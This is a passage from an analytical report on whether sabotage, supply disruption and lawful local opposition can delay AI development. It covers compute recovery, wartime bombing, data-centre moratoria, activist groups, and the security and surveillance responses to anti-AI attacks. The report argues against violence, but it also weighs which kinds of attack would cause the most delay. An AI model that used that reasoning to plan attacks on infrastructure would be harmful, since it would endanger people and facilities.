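The calculation also assumes that compute keeps growing at its present rate. Epoch AI doubts that this can last long, since spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's economic output. If growth slows, any loss will take longer to make up. If compute took two years to double, making up a 5% loss would take nearly two months, and making up a loss of half would take two years.

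A group could therefore cause more delay by slowing growth than by destroying machines. If annual growth fell from 2.5-fold to 2-fold and stayed there, compute would be about nine months behind its old path after three years, roughly the same delay as from losing half of it today. Higher interest rates, nervous investors or new laws could slow growth this much. A frightening series of attacks conceivably could too, by raising the cost of insurance or making banks reluctant to lend. Huntingdon Life Sciences lost its bank and its brokers this way, but it was a small company with one unpopular business. AI's largest funders are among the richest companies in the world and pay for much of their construction out of their own profits.

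### Whether compute measures progress

Compute is only a proxy for AI capability, which is what people actually fear or want. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, measures capability more directly with a "time horizon". Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the task length, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which a model is predicted to succeed with a given reliability, usually 50%. The tasks are mostly in software, so the measure provides little information about many other kinds of work.

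*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. By May 2026, METR was already warning that its time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. Suppose that time horizons double every four months, and that losing 5% of compute really did delay everything by 20 days. Few users would notice that the best model's time horizon was about a tenth shorter than it would otherwise have been, or that it reached that length three weeks late.

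Progress also comes from better methods, which survive the loss of a building. AI models now do part of the research that produces those methods. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually full access to the company's internal data. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities at Anthropic have been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and AI's own work probably accounts for most of the increase. The uncertainty range is 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot properly check the result.

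It is unclear whether using AI to speed up AI research makes development easier or harder to delay. A company that progresses twice as fast can recover from a delay in half the time. But AI systems that do research run on chips, so a company that lost half its chips would also lose some of its research capacity. In *Updates from METR report*, the AI forecaster Davidson (2026) thinks the recent doubling in the pace of progress rules out compute already being a severe limit, though he thinks it could still become one.

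For now, companies that lost computing power could protect research by cutting back service to customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used roughly half of its compute in 2025 to answer customers and the other half for research and training. If it lost a quarter of its machines, it could keep every research project going by giving customers slower answers or tighter limits. This would reduce the revenue that pays for later research, so it would work for months but perhaps not for years. On balance, the table's figures are more likely to be too high than too low for a single loss, and they are much less certain for a prolonged one.

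### If chip production stopped

The best objection to the replacement argument is that the industry depends on a few things that are hard to replace. Yudkowsky himself says chips are what limits AI. Nvidia designs the chips that provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, and only a handful of companies can manufacture chips that advanced. Their factories cost tens of billions of dollars and take years to build. If all production stopped for two years, the world's compute would stop growing for that time, a longer delay than losing three-quarters of all existing AI computers would cause.

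Accidents and natural disasters give some idea of how quickly concentrated industries recover. When a strong earthquake hit Taiwan in April 2024, the island's largest chipmaker had more than 70% of its equipment working again within ten hours. A fire at a Japanese factory in March 2021 stopped production of car chips for about a month, and the factory needed about three months to return to full output. Car makers, already short of chips, made fewer cars as a result. In 2011, floods in Thailand, which then made over 40% of the world's hard disk drives, cut worldwide shipments by almost a third in one quarter. Prices rose sharply, but shipments had largely recovered by the middle of 2012.

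These industries recovered in days or months because most of the equipment survived, customers sent help, and nobody was trying to stop the repairs. Rebuilding a factory from nothing would take much longer, so these disasters are weak evidence of how long recovery would take in the worst case.

War is a better comparison for deliberate and repeated damage. In 1943 American bombers attacked the German town that made about half of the country's ball bearings, which nearly every machine needed. The raids did serious damage, but American losses were heavy, including 60 bombers on one day in October. Germany used up its stocks, redesigned machines to need fewer bearings and moved production elsewhere. After the war the US Strategic Bombing Survey found no evidence that the campaign had measurably affected essential war production. The 1944 campaign against German fuel plants was much more effective,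 and by September the output of aviation fuel had fallen by more than nine-tenths. But fleets of heavy bombers had to return whenever the Germans had made repairs.

AI chips may be more like fuel than ball bearings, since nobody has a good substitute for them. A war in East Asia could plausibly delay AI by years, and it is the only scenario here in which physical damage clearly would. Even then, Epoch AI points out that companies can research and train new models with a fixed amount of compute, so progress would slow rather than stop. Governments would also rebuild. The United States, China, Japan and the European Union have all been subsidising chip factories at home, partly because they fear losing supplies from abroad. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists how long rebuilding would take among the questions that still need research.

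None of this would let a small movement stop chip production. The disasters that interrupted it affected whole regions, and the companies and governments that depend on these factories have strong reasons to protect them. The concentration of chipmaking matters much more for a treaty. Yudkowsky's proposal to gather the chips in a limited number of data centres under international supervision is imaginable only because so few companies make them.

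### Sabotage between states

Some strategists think states could slow AI by threatening to sabotage it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, calls this idea "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. If one country seemed close to an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would damage the project. Every government would know this and hold back. Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI, examine a similar scenario and note that the threat alone might slow AI.

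They doubt it would be stable, because it works only while governments can see what their rivals are building and can interfere with it. Governments can probably do both today, since frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but might not be able to if developers came to need fewer. They also rate the risk of war in this scenario as high, and would prefer that governments agree on a halt and the means to enforce it.

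Even if the theory is right, it gives little reason to think a movement could do the same. States have intelligence services that can detect when a project has resumed, and they can keep interfering for decades and survive retaliation. A movement's members go to prison, and the movements described so far have been small and have acted irregularly. Even the Volcano Group has averaged only about one attack a year. ETA kept up a much heavier campaign at Lemóniz, but it had money, weapons and many supporters.

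Deterrence also requires a bargain. A government that threatens sabotage can promise to refrain if its rival holds back, and the rival has some reason to believe it. A leaderless movement cannot make that promise, because nobody in it can call off the other cells. An AI company that gave in to one cell might still be attacked by another, so it would gain little by giving in. Barnett and Scher add that the scheme needs security strong enough to keep advanced AI from non-state groups but weak enough for foreign governments to get through. The theory therefore assumes that states can sabotage these projects in ways that smaller groups cannot.

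States have also struggled to stop technology programmes through sabotage. A cyberattack widely attributed to the United States and Israel destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. Estimates of the delay range from a few months to about two years. The United States and Israel have two of the world's most capable intelligence services, and the target was a single programme in a country that was under sanctions and could not easily buy new parts.

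AI might narrow the gap in capability between states and small groups, since published models are only about half a year behind the best private ones in cybersecurity. There is little sign of this yet. Polls that Epoch AI ran with Ipsos in June and September 2026 found no detectable rise in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident, though a poll of the public would miss attacks on companies. AI companies can also use stronger models to find and fix their own weaknesses before anyone else finds them. A small group might one day do damage out of proportion to its size, but it would have to keep doing it month after month while companies replaced their losses and built more.

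## What lawful opposition has stopped

Residents who oppose a data centre can stop it before any computers arrive, because the developer usually needs a council's permission to build. A saboteur has to damage computers faster than companies can install them. American residents have stopped data centres dozens of times since 2023, far more often than attackers have stopped anything connected with AI. Data centre construction has nevertheless kept growing.

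### Blocked and delayed projects

The most widely quoted figures come from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs. It sells reports on the political risks to data centres, so it has some interest in making the risks look large, but it publishes its definitions. Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* counts a project as *blocked* if the authorities refused permission or the developer withdrew because of local opposition, and as *delayed* if opposition disrupted its timetable but the developer is still seeking approval. The researchers collect cases from local news, government filings, petitions and social media. They warn against blaming every delay on activists, because power supply, regulation and the market also affect these projects.

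By this method, opponents blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed another $46 billion between 2023 and March 2025. But about four-fifths of the blocked total came from two projects whose developers soon tried again in the same area. Tract withdrew a $14 billion proposal near Phoenix in May 2024 after residents objected, then announced a similar project nearby three months later, this time with the mayor's support. DC Blox withdrew a $500 million project near Richmond, Virginia, and returned to the same site with a building a third of the size.

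"Delayed" covers an even wider range of cases. More than half of the $46 billion was for one development in Prince William County, Virginia, which opponents were fighting in court. The total also includes a $3 billion project that a Virginia county put off in July 2024 and approved in October.

The amounts have since grown quickly. Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 Update* reported $98 billion blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. For all of 2025, its *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* gives both $152 billion and "at least $156 billion". The record so far is the first quarter of 2026, when its *Q1 2026* counted at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reported 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, a sharp fall but still more than half of the large projects Data Center Watch had started tracking in those months.

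These reports add up to about $420 billion since 2023. That is probably too high, because two of them both cover the first three months of 2025, and a project held up twice may be counted twice.

Counts of cancellations alone are much lower. The news site Heatmap found that two American projects were cancelled after local opposition in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025 (Uptime Intelligence, 2026, *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows*). The climate company Relae, which keeps a separate list, counted 16 projects stopped by community opposition in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier (Johnson, 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*). McLaren (2026, *Data center cancellations double*) gives an estimate of $64 billion for the investment halted in that quarter. Data Center Watch's first total was also $64 billion, but it covered more than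 two years.

Most of these projects met ordinary opposition such as petitions, crowded hearings, lawsuits and elections. In Warrenton, Virginia, voters removed every council member on the ballot who had supported an Amazon data centre, a far larger effect than any attack on an AI company has had. Some officials have also received threats, so lawful pressure may not explain every refusal.

### Moratoria

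New York went further than any other state in 2026. On 4 June its legislature passed a one-year moratorium on certain permits for large data centres, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly (Best Law Firms, *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*). On 14 July Governor Kathy Hochul issued a narrower executive order, which pauses state environmental permits for up to a year for projects of 50 megawatts or more (Axios, 2026, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order*). The legislature's stricter bill had still not reached her desk on 2 December, Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*.

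The order affected 39 pending applications, which is a lot for New York but not for the industry. Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale* reports that the New York and New Jersey market had 657 megawatts of operating capacity at the end of 2025. Virginia had 11,275 megawatts, about 17 times as much.

A pause in Texas could matter more, because Texas and Virginia are the industry's two favourite states. On 3 August the Texan authorities received orders to audit large electricity projects and temporarily stop connecting new data centres to the grid. Gaus (2026), in *Data Center Backlash Comes to Texas*, notes that customers had requested 474 gigawatts, mostly for data centres, when the Texan grid's record peak was 91. Developers could not have built nearly that much, so some of the projects the audit removes will have existed only on paper.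 Gaus, chief economist at a construction data company, also expects the pause to favour data centres that generate their own power.

Many smaller places have acted against data centres before anyone proposed one there. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) describes how Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium because Google had proposed a data centre in a neighbouring town in Minnesota. Independence County, Arkansas, has a moratorium until 2031. If enough places do this, a developer who loses in one town will find it harder to move to the next. But the United States has more than 3,000 counties, and a developer needs only one of them to agree.

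### The votes of 3 November

Voters sided against data centres on 40 of 41 local ballot measures in the midterm elections, according to Bonatesta (2026), *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*. They approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centres and defeated 13 that would have helped or endorsed them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes CNBC, which also counted 41 measures, across ten states, but described them as restrictions on construction. That description is not quite right, because it doesn't fit the 13 measures that favoured data centres.

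The 27 included five complete bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoria. Nine of the 41 measures were non-binding. Ohio, which already has more than 200 data centres, had 21 of the 41 (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

Measures usually reach the ballot where people are already angry, so these towns were not typical of America. But opposition is evidently much more widespread. Trapnell cites an October poll in which 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres, and nearly three-quarters of Americans told Gallup that they opposed building one in their area.

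### Whether total building slowed

In October 2026, American spending on data-centre construction reached an annual rate of $105 billion, Peck (2026) reported in *Data center boom stays red-hot*. That was 94% higher than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Data-Center Construction Spending Reaches Record Annualized $105.2 Billion* (2026). So the year with the most cancellations also had the most building. Construction might have grown faster without the opposition, but nobody has measured by how much.

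Data Center Watch's figures for the first half of 2026 come to $198 billion. Against the rate of construction, it looks as though opponents stopped nearly two years' worth of building in six months. Against the $720–740 billion that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend in 2026, it looks like about a quarter of the industry's investment. Neither comparison is sound, for several reasons:

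- The blocked and delayed sums are the announced values of whole projects, which developers would have spent over many years. Construction figures measure the work done in one period.
- The construction figures come from the US Census Bureau, which leaves out the servers and racks inside the buildings, as Downing (2026) explains in *Spending on U.S. data center buildings hits record $85 billion annual pace*. Announced values often include them.
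- The four companies' spending is worldwide.
- Some of the blocked projects would have failed anyway, for lack of power, money or a tenant.

If a developer plans to spend $10 billion on a campus over five years and a lawsuit delays it by three months, the "delayed" total includes the full $10 billion. But the lawsuit has postponed only about $500 million of spending in the first year, and the developer may still build everything.

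Data Center Watch counts a new proposal on a nearby site as a separate project, so its totals don't separate lost capacity from capacity that moved. There is some evidence that capacity moved. The pipeline of projects in the main American markets shrank slightly in 2025, from about 6,350 megawatts to 5,990, while the national boom continued. Developers were probably going to newer areas, though a power shortage in the main markets would have had the same effect.

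Power and equipment are also serious causes of delay. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported a forecast by the data company Sightline Climate that up to half of the data centres due worldwide in 2026 could be late, partly because of opposition. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, rejected a similar claim about American sites but agreed that some projects were late or cancelled.

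Gaus expects the pushback to "slow, but not stop development", with growth falling towards single digits within a couple of years. If he is right, this could delay AI more than any attack has, because a lasting fall in growth matters more than a single loss of machines. But computing power can still grow when construction slows, because a company that cannot get a new building can put newer chips in an old one or build abroad.

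Most local opponents are also not trying to stop AI. They worry about electricity bills, water, noise and property values. Some would accept a quieter data center with its own water supply, and nearly all would accept one in another county.

### PauseAI and Stop AI

The Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in 2023. The group wants an international treaty to stop companies from training the most powerful general AI systems until they can show that the systems are safe and under democratic control. It tells its supporters to protest peacefully and obey the law.

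Stop AI, which began in California in 2024, has gone further, calling for a permanent ban on such systems and the destruction of existing general-purpose models. Both groups forbid violence, but only Stop AI accepts some illegal acts, and police have arrested its members for blocking OpenAI's entrance.

No company or government is known to have paused frontier training because of either group. An earlier and much larger appeal came from the Future of Life Institute, an American charity, which published an open letter in March 2023 asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading laboratory announced a pause, and one signatory, Elon Musk, started his own AI company that year.

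PauseAI has had more success with smaller requests. In August 2025 its British branch published a letter in which 60 parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a promise on safety reporting. The letter asked for information and a clearer commitment rather than a pause. In the United States, PauseAI's supporters campaigned against a proposal to stop states regulating AI, which the Senate removed from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. State attorneys general, Republican governors and child-safety groups also opposed the proposal, so it would probably have failed without PauseAI's campaign.

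Stop AI is good at getting publicity. In November 2025, an investigator from the San Francisco public defender's office served Sam Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage, in connection with a case against Stop AI protesters. News outlets around the world reported it, but OpenAI carried on as before.

Two or three years may be too soon to judge either group fairly. A data-centre campaign can succeed by persuading one town council to refuse a permit, whereas PauseAI needs several governments to agree to something that each would see as a sacrifice.

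### Recombinant DNA

Scientists have paused their own research before. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria, and some feared creating a dangerous microbe. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other involved DNA from viruses, including some that cause tumours in animals.

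Berg later wrote that scientists universally observed the pause. It was short and covered only some experiments. The field was small enough that its scientists knew one another, and most of them depended on public grants. The request came from leading scientists who were giving up their own experiments, which must have made it harder to dismiss.

The pause ended as planned in February 1975, when about 140 scientists meeting at Asilomar, California, agreed to resume most of the work with safety precautions matched to the risk. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed rules in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as experience suggested that the danger was smaller than people had feared. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which is now one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, imposed its own moratorium on the riskier work in 1976 and replaced it with local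 rules early the next year.

This was a delay of several months, and it probably made the field more acceptable to the public. A similar pause would be harder to arrange for AI because private companies do most of the leading work and compete for customers. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that once corporate scientists dominate a field, it is too late for an agreement like the one at Asilomar.

### Human cloning

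The restraint on human reproductive cloning has lasted much longer. Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997. The Council of Europe opened a treaty against cloning human beings for signature in January 1998, Britain made it a crime in 2001, and dozens of other countries have banned it. The United States, however, has no federal ban, and the United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005 because governments could not agree about cloning embryos for medical research. Nearly 30 years after Dolly, there has been no confirmed birth of a cloned human. A company linked to a religious sect said in 2002 that it had produced a cloned baby, but it never provided proof.

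The laws probably deserve only part of the credit, because a ban on something dangerous, unprofitable and unpopular is fairly easy to keep. Scientists had made 277 reconstructed eggs to get Dolly, and cloned animals often died young or had serious defects. No responsible doctor would have taken that risk with a child. Hardly anyone needed a clone, since infertile couples had other treatments, and a country gained no military or economic advantage by allowing cloning. The idea also disgusted most people.

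The cloning ban comes closer to a halt than any other example here, but it stopped only one use of the technique. The technique itself continued to improve, and in 2018 scientists in Shanghai announced that they had cloned monkeys. An AI equivalent would be a ban on a particular kind of system while other AI research continued. It would be harder to maintain than the cloning ban, because frontier AI is already profitable and governments think they need it.

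### Stigma

In a 2023 essay, *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI development*, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that moral stigma could act faster than regulation and might make it unnecessary. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.) Laws take years to write, companies lobby against them, and they apply only within national borders. If people came to regard building AGI as shameful, talented graduates would avoid the industry, employees would leave, and investors and suppliers would look for other business.

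Miller correctly predicted a backlash, but he was too optimistic about its effects, at least so far. Since he wrote, companies have spent record sums on AI, and they have not run out of researchers, lenders or suppliers. Some people may have refused to work on AI for moral reasons, but they have been too few to slow its development noticeably.

The backlash has also worked mainly through the institutions that Miller thought too slow. Angry residents got councils to refuse permits and states to declare moratoria. People can oppose a data centre next door without condemning its owners or the people who use AI. Cloning is a better example of what Miller had in mind, because scientists were ashamed to try it. But cloning was shameful before anyone depended on it, while many people who distrust AI use it every day.

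### The 2043 forecast

Also in 2023, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders estimated the chance of "transformative" AGI by 2043, meaning AI that could do nearly all valuable human work at human cost or less. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* lists ten conditions that would all have to be met and gives the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were met. They include inventing the algorithms (60%), making AGI cheap enough to run (16%) and avoiding a major war (70%). Another is avoiding derailment by regulation, also at 70%, which implies a 30% chance that people would deliberately slow AI enough to miss the date. Multiplying all ten probabilities gives 0.4%.

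Deliberate slowing makes little difference to that estimate, which would rise from 0.4% to about 0.6% if regulation were certain not to interfere. Most of the doubt behind the estimate was about whether AI would work and what it would cost.

That part of the forecast looks much less plausible now that AI models do some of the research that improves their successors. The 30% figure for regulation is harder to judge because 17 years remain. No government has yet clearly delayed frontier models by limiting their training, and the strictest measures so far concern land, permits and electricity.

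Fast progress could raise or lower that number. More capable AI frightens more people, and governments may agree to restrictions they would reject today. But fast progress also leaves them less time to agree. The scientists at Asilomar needed seven months to settle the rules for a small field that had already stopped its riskiest experiments.

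## What attempts at obstruction would do to AI safety

The best reason anyone could give for obstructing AI is that it would allow more time to agree on rules. AI safety, the work of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, includes technical research as well as laws and treaties, and both may need years that fast progress doesn't allow. But an attack that gained a little time could still leave everyone less safe, because the way a delay comes about can affect how careful developers are, how much outsiders can see of their work, and whether governments listen to people who warn about AI.

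### The case for delay

Researchers do not yet know how to ensure that an AI much more capable than people would do what people want. If they are making progress on this, each extra month before such a system exists makes a catastrophe slightly less likely. Suppose another year of safety research would lower the chance of human extinction by two percentage points. Losing 5% of the world's AI compute might delay such a system by about 20 days, which would lower that chance by about 0.1 points. With eight billion people alive, this is equivalent to saving nearly nine million lives in expectation.

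The two points are invented, but this is roughly why even a short delay can look valuable to someone who expects extinction. However, if the attack that caused the delay raised the chance of extinction by slightly more than 0.1 points in some other way, it would do more harm than good. Nobody can measure increases or decreases that small.

A delay might have some value even if it did not change the outcome. A reader of *Terrorism is bad actually*, an essay by a writer sympathetic to AI safety, asked whether violence could at least give "a month or two of normalcy" to the families of people who thought disaster was close and international cooperation hopeless.

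Delaying AI development would not necessarily help safety research. Safety researchers need the same chips as developers to study frontier models, and a company that lost computers might well cut safety work first because it brings in little money. Some problems may appear only in more capable models, so researchers could not use all of the extra time well. If factories kept making chips while training was interrupted, companies could train much larger models afterwards, and progress might be unusually fast. A planned pause that left safety researchers their computers would help safety research much more than an equally long delay caused by sabotage.

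### Less careful developers

*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, an essay for people who judge actions by their consequences, lists 18 reasons to expect violence against AI developers to fail or backfire. The reasons are arguments rather than data, and several overlap. For example, politicians who avoid the movement, journalists who ignore its reasoning and graduates who don't want to join it are all reacting to the same stigma.

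Two AI models were asked to look for mistakes in the essay. One suggested adding the best case for violence, which the essay omits because people might quote it out of context. A commenter noted another weakness, that supporters of terrorism are unlikely to correct the essay's errors.

One of the 18 claims is that attacks on individuals would send talent and money to better-protected places. Something like this happened in primate research, when Nikos Logothetis left Germany for Shanghai. The claim is still conjecture for AI, since no leading researcher or company is publicly known to have moved because of an attack.

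If obstruction pushed AI development elsewhere, it would reduce safety only if the work moved to less careful developers. There is some reason to expect that, because attackers tend to choose nearby, well-known targets. The Montreal vandals damaged an institute whose founder is one of the best-known scientists warning about AI. A developer that publishes its research and welcomes visitors is easier to attack than one that does neither, and Western activists can hardly reach developers in China. On the other hand, trailing companies learn from the leaders, so slowing the leaders might slow the others too.

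Threats could also change a company's leadership. *Rejecting Violence* suggests that leaders who are comfortable with secrecy and quick decisions would rise in a crisis, and that frightened executives might hurry to finish instead of slowing down. Both seem plausible, but there is no direct evidence for either. OpenAI kept releasing models after Sam Altman's home was firebombed in April 2026, but competition would presumably have led it to do so anyway.

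### Secrecy

The essay also predicts that laboratories would use security as a reason to classify research, cancel outside audits and weaken protection for whistleblowers. Attacks have made other laboratories more secretive. Oxford University, for example, hid the name of the contractor that built its animal laboratory. But in 2014 more than 70 organisations involved in British animal research signed an agreement to be more open about their work, partly because secrecy had meant that the public heard about it mainly from opponents.

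No AI company is publicly known to have cancelled a safety audit because of an attack. Six months after the firebombing, Anthropic still gave METR unusually full access to its internal data, and Anthropic may have made its redactions for commercial reasons.

Hiding an executive's travel plans or a building's floor plan does little harm to AI safety, but hiding what a model can do or how it behaved in testing could do a great deal. A company could use a real threat to justify both kinds of secrecy, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which redactions were necessary.

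### Critics as a security threat

Securitisation is the best documented of these effects, although the attacks are only partly responsible for it. In May 2026 WIRED obtained more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centres, where federal, state and local police share intelligence. Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried AI Backlash Could Turn Into* reports that the agencies have begun to watch for what they call "anti-technology extremists". Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of 'anti-tech extremists'* describes one intelligence office's warning that protests against AI could lead to civil unrest or attacks on data centres.

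*Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026) describes one such document. A fusion centre inside the Philadelphia police department sent the bulletin to police agencies across the country. The centre judged that violent extremists were "likely interested" in attacking data centres, but admitted it had no specific information about any plan to do so near Philadelphia. Its evidence included a stranger's online wish to "burn down" data centres, a Facebook meme, and references to the anti-robot movement in the science fiction novel *Dune*. The bulletin also listed "disruptive First Amendment activity" as a sign of risk. The First Amendment protects speech and peaceful assembly, so that phrase could cover a noisy but legal protest.

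The bulletin dates from December 2025, four months before the attacks in Indianapolis and San Francisco, so those attacks can't have prompted it. They probably did make other police forces take it more seriously.

Some of the official suspicion concerns foreign influence rather than violence. *Republicans call on FBI to investigate anti-datacenter sentiment as a Chinese psyop* (Collins, 2026) reports that Republican lawmakers asked the FBI in June 2026 to investigate opposition to data centres as a Chinese influence campaign, even though Republicans led 55% of that opposition. In September, President Trump began posting that opposition to AI was a conspiracy originating in China. Two days later, the Justice Department warned that anyone who furthered a foreign power's goals in public, including at a demonstration, had to notify the government or risk prosecution. *Feds Target AI Critics As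 "Foreign Agents"* (Klippenstein, 2026) treats the warning as aimed at opponents of AI. The warning named no particular protests, so this is an inference from the timing, though a reasonable one.

There is also a campaign to have the government designate AI as critical infrastructure, a status that dams, nuclear plants and hospitals already have. Boguslaw (2026) argues in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* that this would make it easier for AI companies and federal police to exchange information about American citizens, and his sources expect it to be used mainly for surveillance of critics. The proposal he describes came in August from Americans for Responsible Innovation, which he calls an AI booster, though it has also campaigned for stricter regulation of AI. The group argues that AI should be designated because so many other essential services now depend on it, which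 would be a fair argument even if nobody had ever attacked an AI company.

Governments wouldn't necessarily harm safety by treating AI itself as a security matter. Security officials negotiated much of the world's nuclear arms control, and a treaty on AI would need intelligence agencies to look for hidden data centres. Treating AI's critics as a security matter is much more likely to do harm, because employees, scientists and residents who notice a problem may keep quiet.

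### Protection for executives

AI executives have good reason to want guards. Five days after the firebombing, a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby with an envelope bearing an executive's name. He told a guard that the executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone, according to The Currency's *The AI backlash has tech executives fearing for their lives*. The encounter ended without violence. Lin (2026) reports in *Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Dario Amodei last year* that threats against AI executives rose sevenfold in 2026. Companies looking harder for threats may explain part of that increase, but probably not all of it.

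In 2025, Anthropic spent $2.75 million on protecting Amodei, its chief executive, which was more than four times his salary. Meta spent $25.1 million on protecting Mark Zuckerberg that year, down from $27.2 million in 2024, according to Sherwood News' *Health giants and other S&P 500 companies spent big on executive security*. All this spending came before the attacks of April 2026.

Companies outside AI were also spending more on executive security. Equilar's *Early Look* (2026) found that over a third of the large American companies in the S&P 500 index paid for some executives' security in 2025. Among those that did, the median value of that security rose 20% in a year, to about $130,000. Equilar connects the change partly to the killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive. The increase is therefore weak evidence of the effect of anti-AI violence in particular, and the spending is too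 small to slow any company down.

### Monitoring of activists

In September 2026, Boguslaw reported in *The American Prospect* that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor activists who oppose rapid AI development. He, not the company, called its approach "pre-crime". Anthropic did not answer his request for comment, so its side of the story comes from a podcast interview, a job advertisement and remarks to other newspapers.

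In the interview, a security manager said a contractor had given about an hour's notice that organisers had brought a protest forward. Anthropic then took a visiting executive to his hotel by another route and through a service entrance. Another manager said the goal was to move from reacting to incidents towards predicting and preventing them.

The job advertisement offered a salary of up to $230,000 for tracking and investigating global threats "including geopolitical instability, terrorism, crime, activism" and spying by foreign states. In July Anthropic told *The Wall Street Journal* that it monitors people whose behaviour worries it, through what it called a "person-of-interest process", to notice early if they become more threatening. The newspaper reported that Anthropic's security staff had already been tracking several of the people involved in incidents the company reported to the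 police.

Some of these practices are more worrying than others. An executive who avoids a protest by using another door harms nobody. Listing activism next to terrorism is harder to defend, because investigators may then treat campaigners as suspects. People on a company's list also have no obvious way to find out they are on it or to correct a mistake.

A case from San Francisco shows how hard it can be to judge a threat. Anthropic told the police that a man had written to Claude, its chatbot, that he had bought a rifle and had Amodei "in his sights". The man later told a newspaper that he was joking. Anthropic declined to show the police the messages, citing its own policy. This gave the man's privacy some protection but left the police with an accusation they could not easily check. A company that ignored such a message would be blamed if the threat proved real. A legal expert quoted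 in Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* expects that as AI companies become more hated, they will come under more pressure to report people, including some they know are harmless.

### Security and civil liberties

Counter-terrorism agencies usually look for organisations, money transfers and loyalty to a known ideology. The Counter Extremism Project, drawing on the April 2026 study from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, points out that someone who attacks a data centre may have none of these. The attacker might be a resident angry about a planning decision or a worker who blames automation for losing his job. If companies improve their security, attackers may choose easier targets, such as local officials without guards. These are fair reasons for the police to pay attention and for companies to share information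 about specific threats.

Civil-liberties lawyers object to how broadly agencies are looking for threats. Paul Hetznecker, a Philadelphia civil rights lawyer, told Sledge and Biddle that the fusion centre was associating terrorists with people who had "legitimate, popular political concerns". Fusion centres have issued warnings about Black Lives Matter protesters and opponents of oil pipelines. In 2010 the governor of Pennsylvania apologised after the state's homeland security office paid a private firm for reports on groups that included opponents of gas drilling.

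The Counter Extremism Project suggests a better test, in which police look for a specific target, the ability to attack it and signs of preparation, and do not treat opposition to AI as a warning sign by itself. The man in Anthropic's lobby would deserve attention under that test, but somebody who posted a joke about *Dune* would not.

The project also reports the West Point study's warning that treating lawful opponents as a threat could convince some of them that peaceful protest is useless, and so lead to more violence. This is a theory, and the study does not forecast how often attacks will happen. The suggested remedies would be worth having even if the theory were wrong. They include open approval procedures, published figures for power and water use, and a real chance for residents to appeal.

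### The reputation of safety advocates

After the firebombing, opponents of AI regulation blamed people who had warned about extinction. It is hard to tell how much this hurt the people they blamed. Local campaigns against data centres kept winning, but mostly over electricity bills, water and noise. A politician could easily oppose a data centre but refuse to meet someone who wanted a treaty to prevent extinction. Experiments on the radical flank effect are little help either, since some found that a violent group made moderates look better by comparison.

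A commenter on *Rejecting Violence* doubted that violence would damage the mainstream movement, because it would come from a separate faction that wanted to distinguish itself. The commenter argued that "deep green" radicals and environmental saboteurs have had little effect on ordinary climate campaigning. The comparison is reasonable, and environmental groups did remain respectable. But a fairly small number of arsonists, who killed nobody, made "ecoterrorism" a common word, and American officials used it for years.

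Outsiders may also not recognise that a faction is separate from AI safety groups. The man charged with the attack on Altman's home had posted in PauseAI's online forum, and the group then had to explain that he had no role in it. Answering questions about someone like this leaves a small organisation with less time to talk to legislators.

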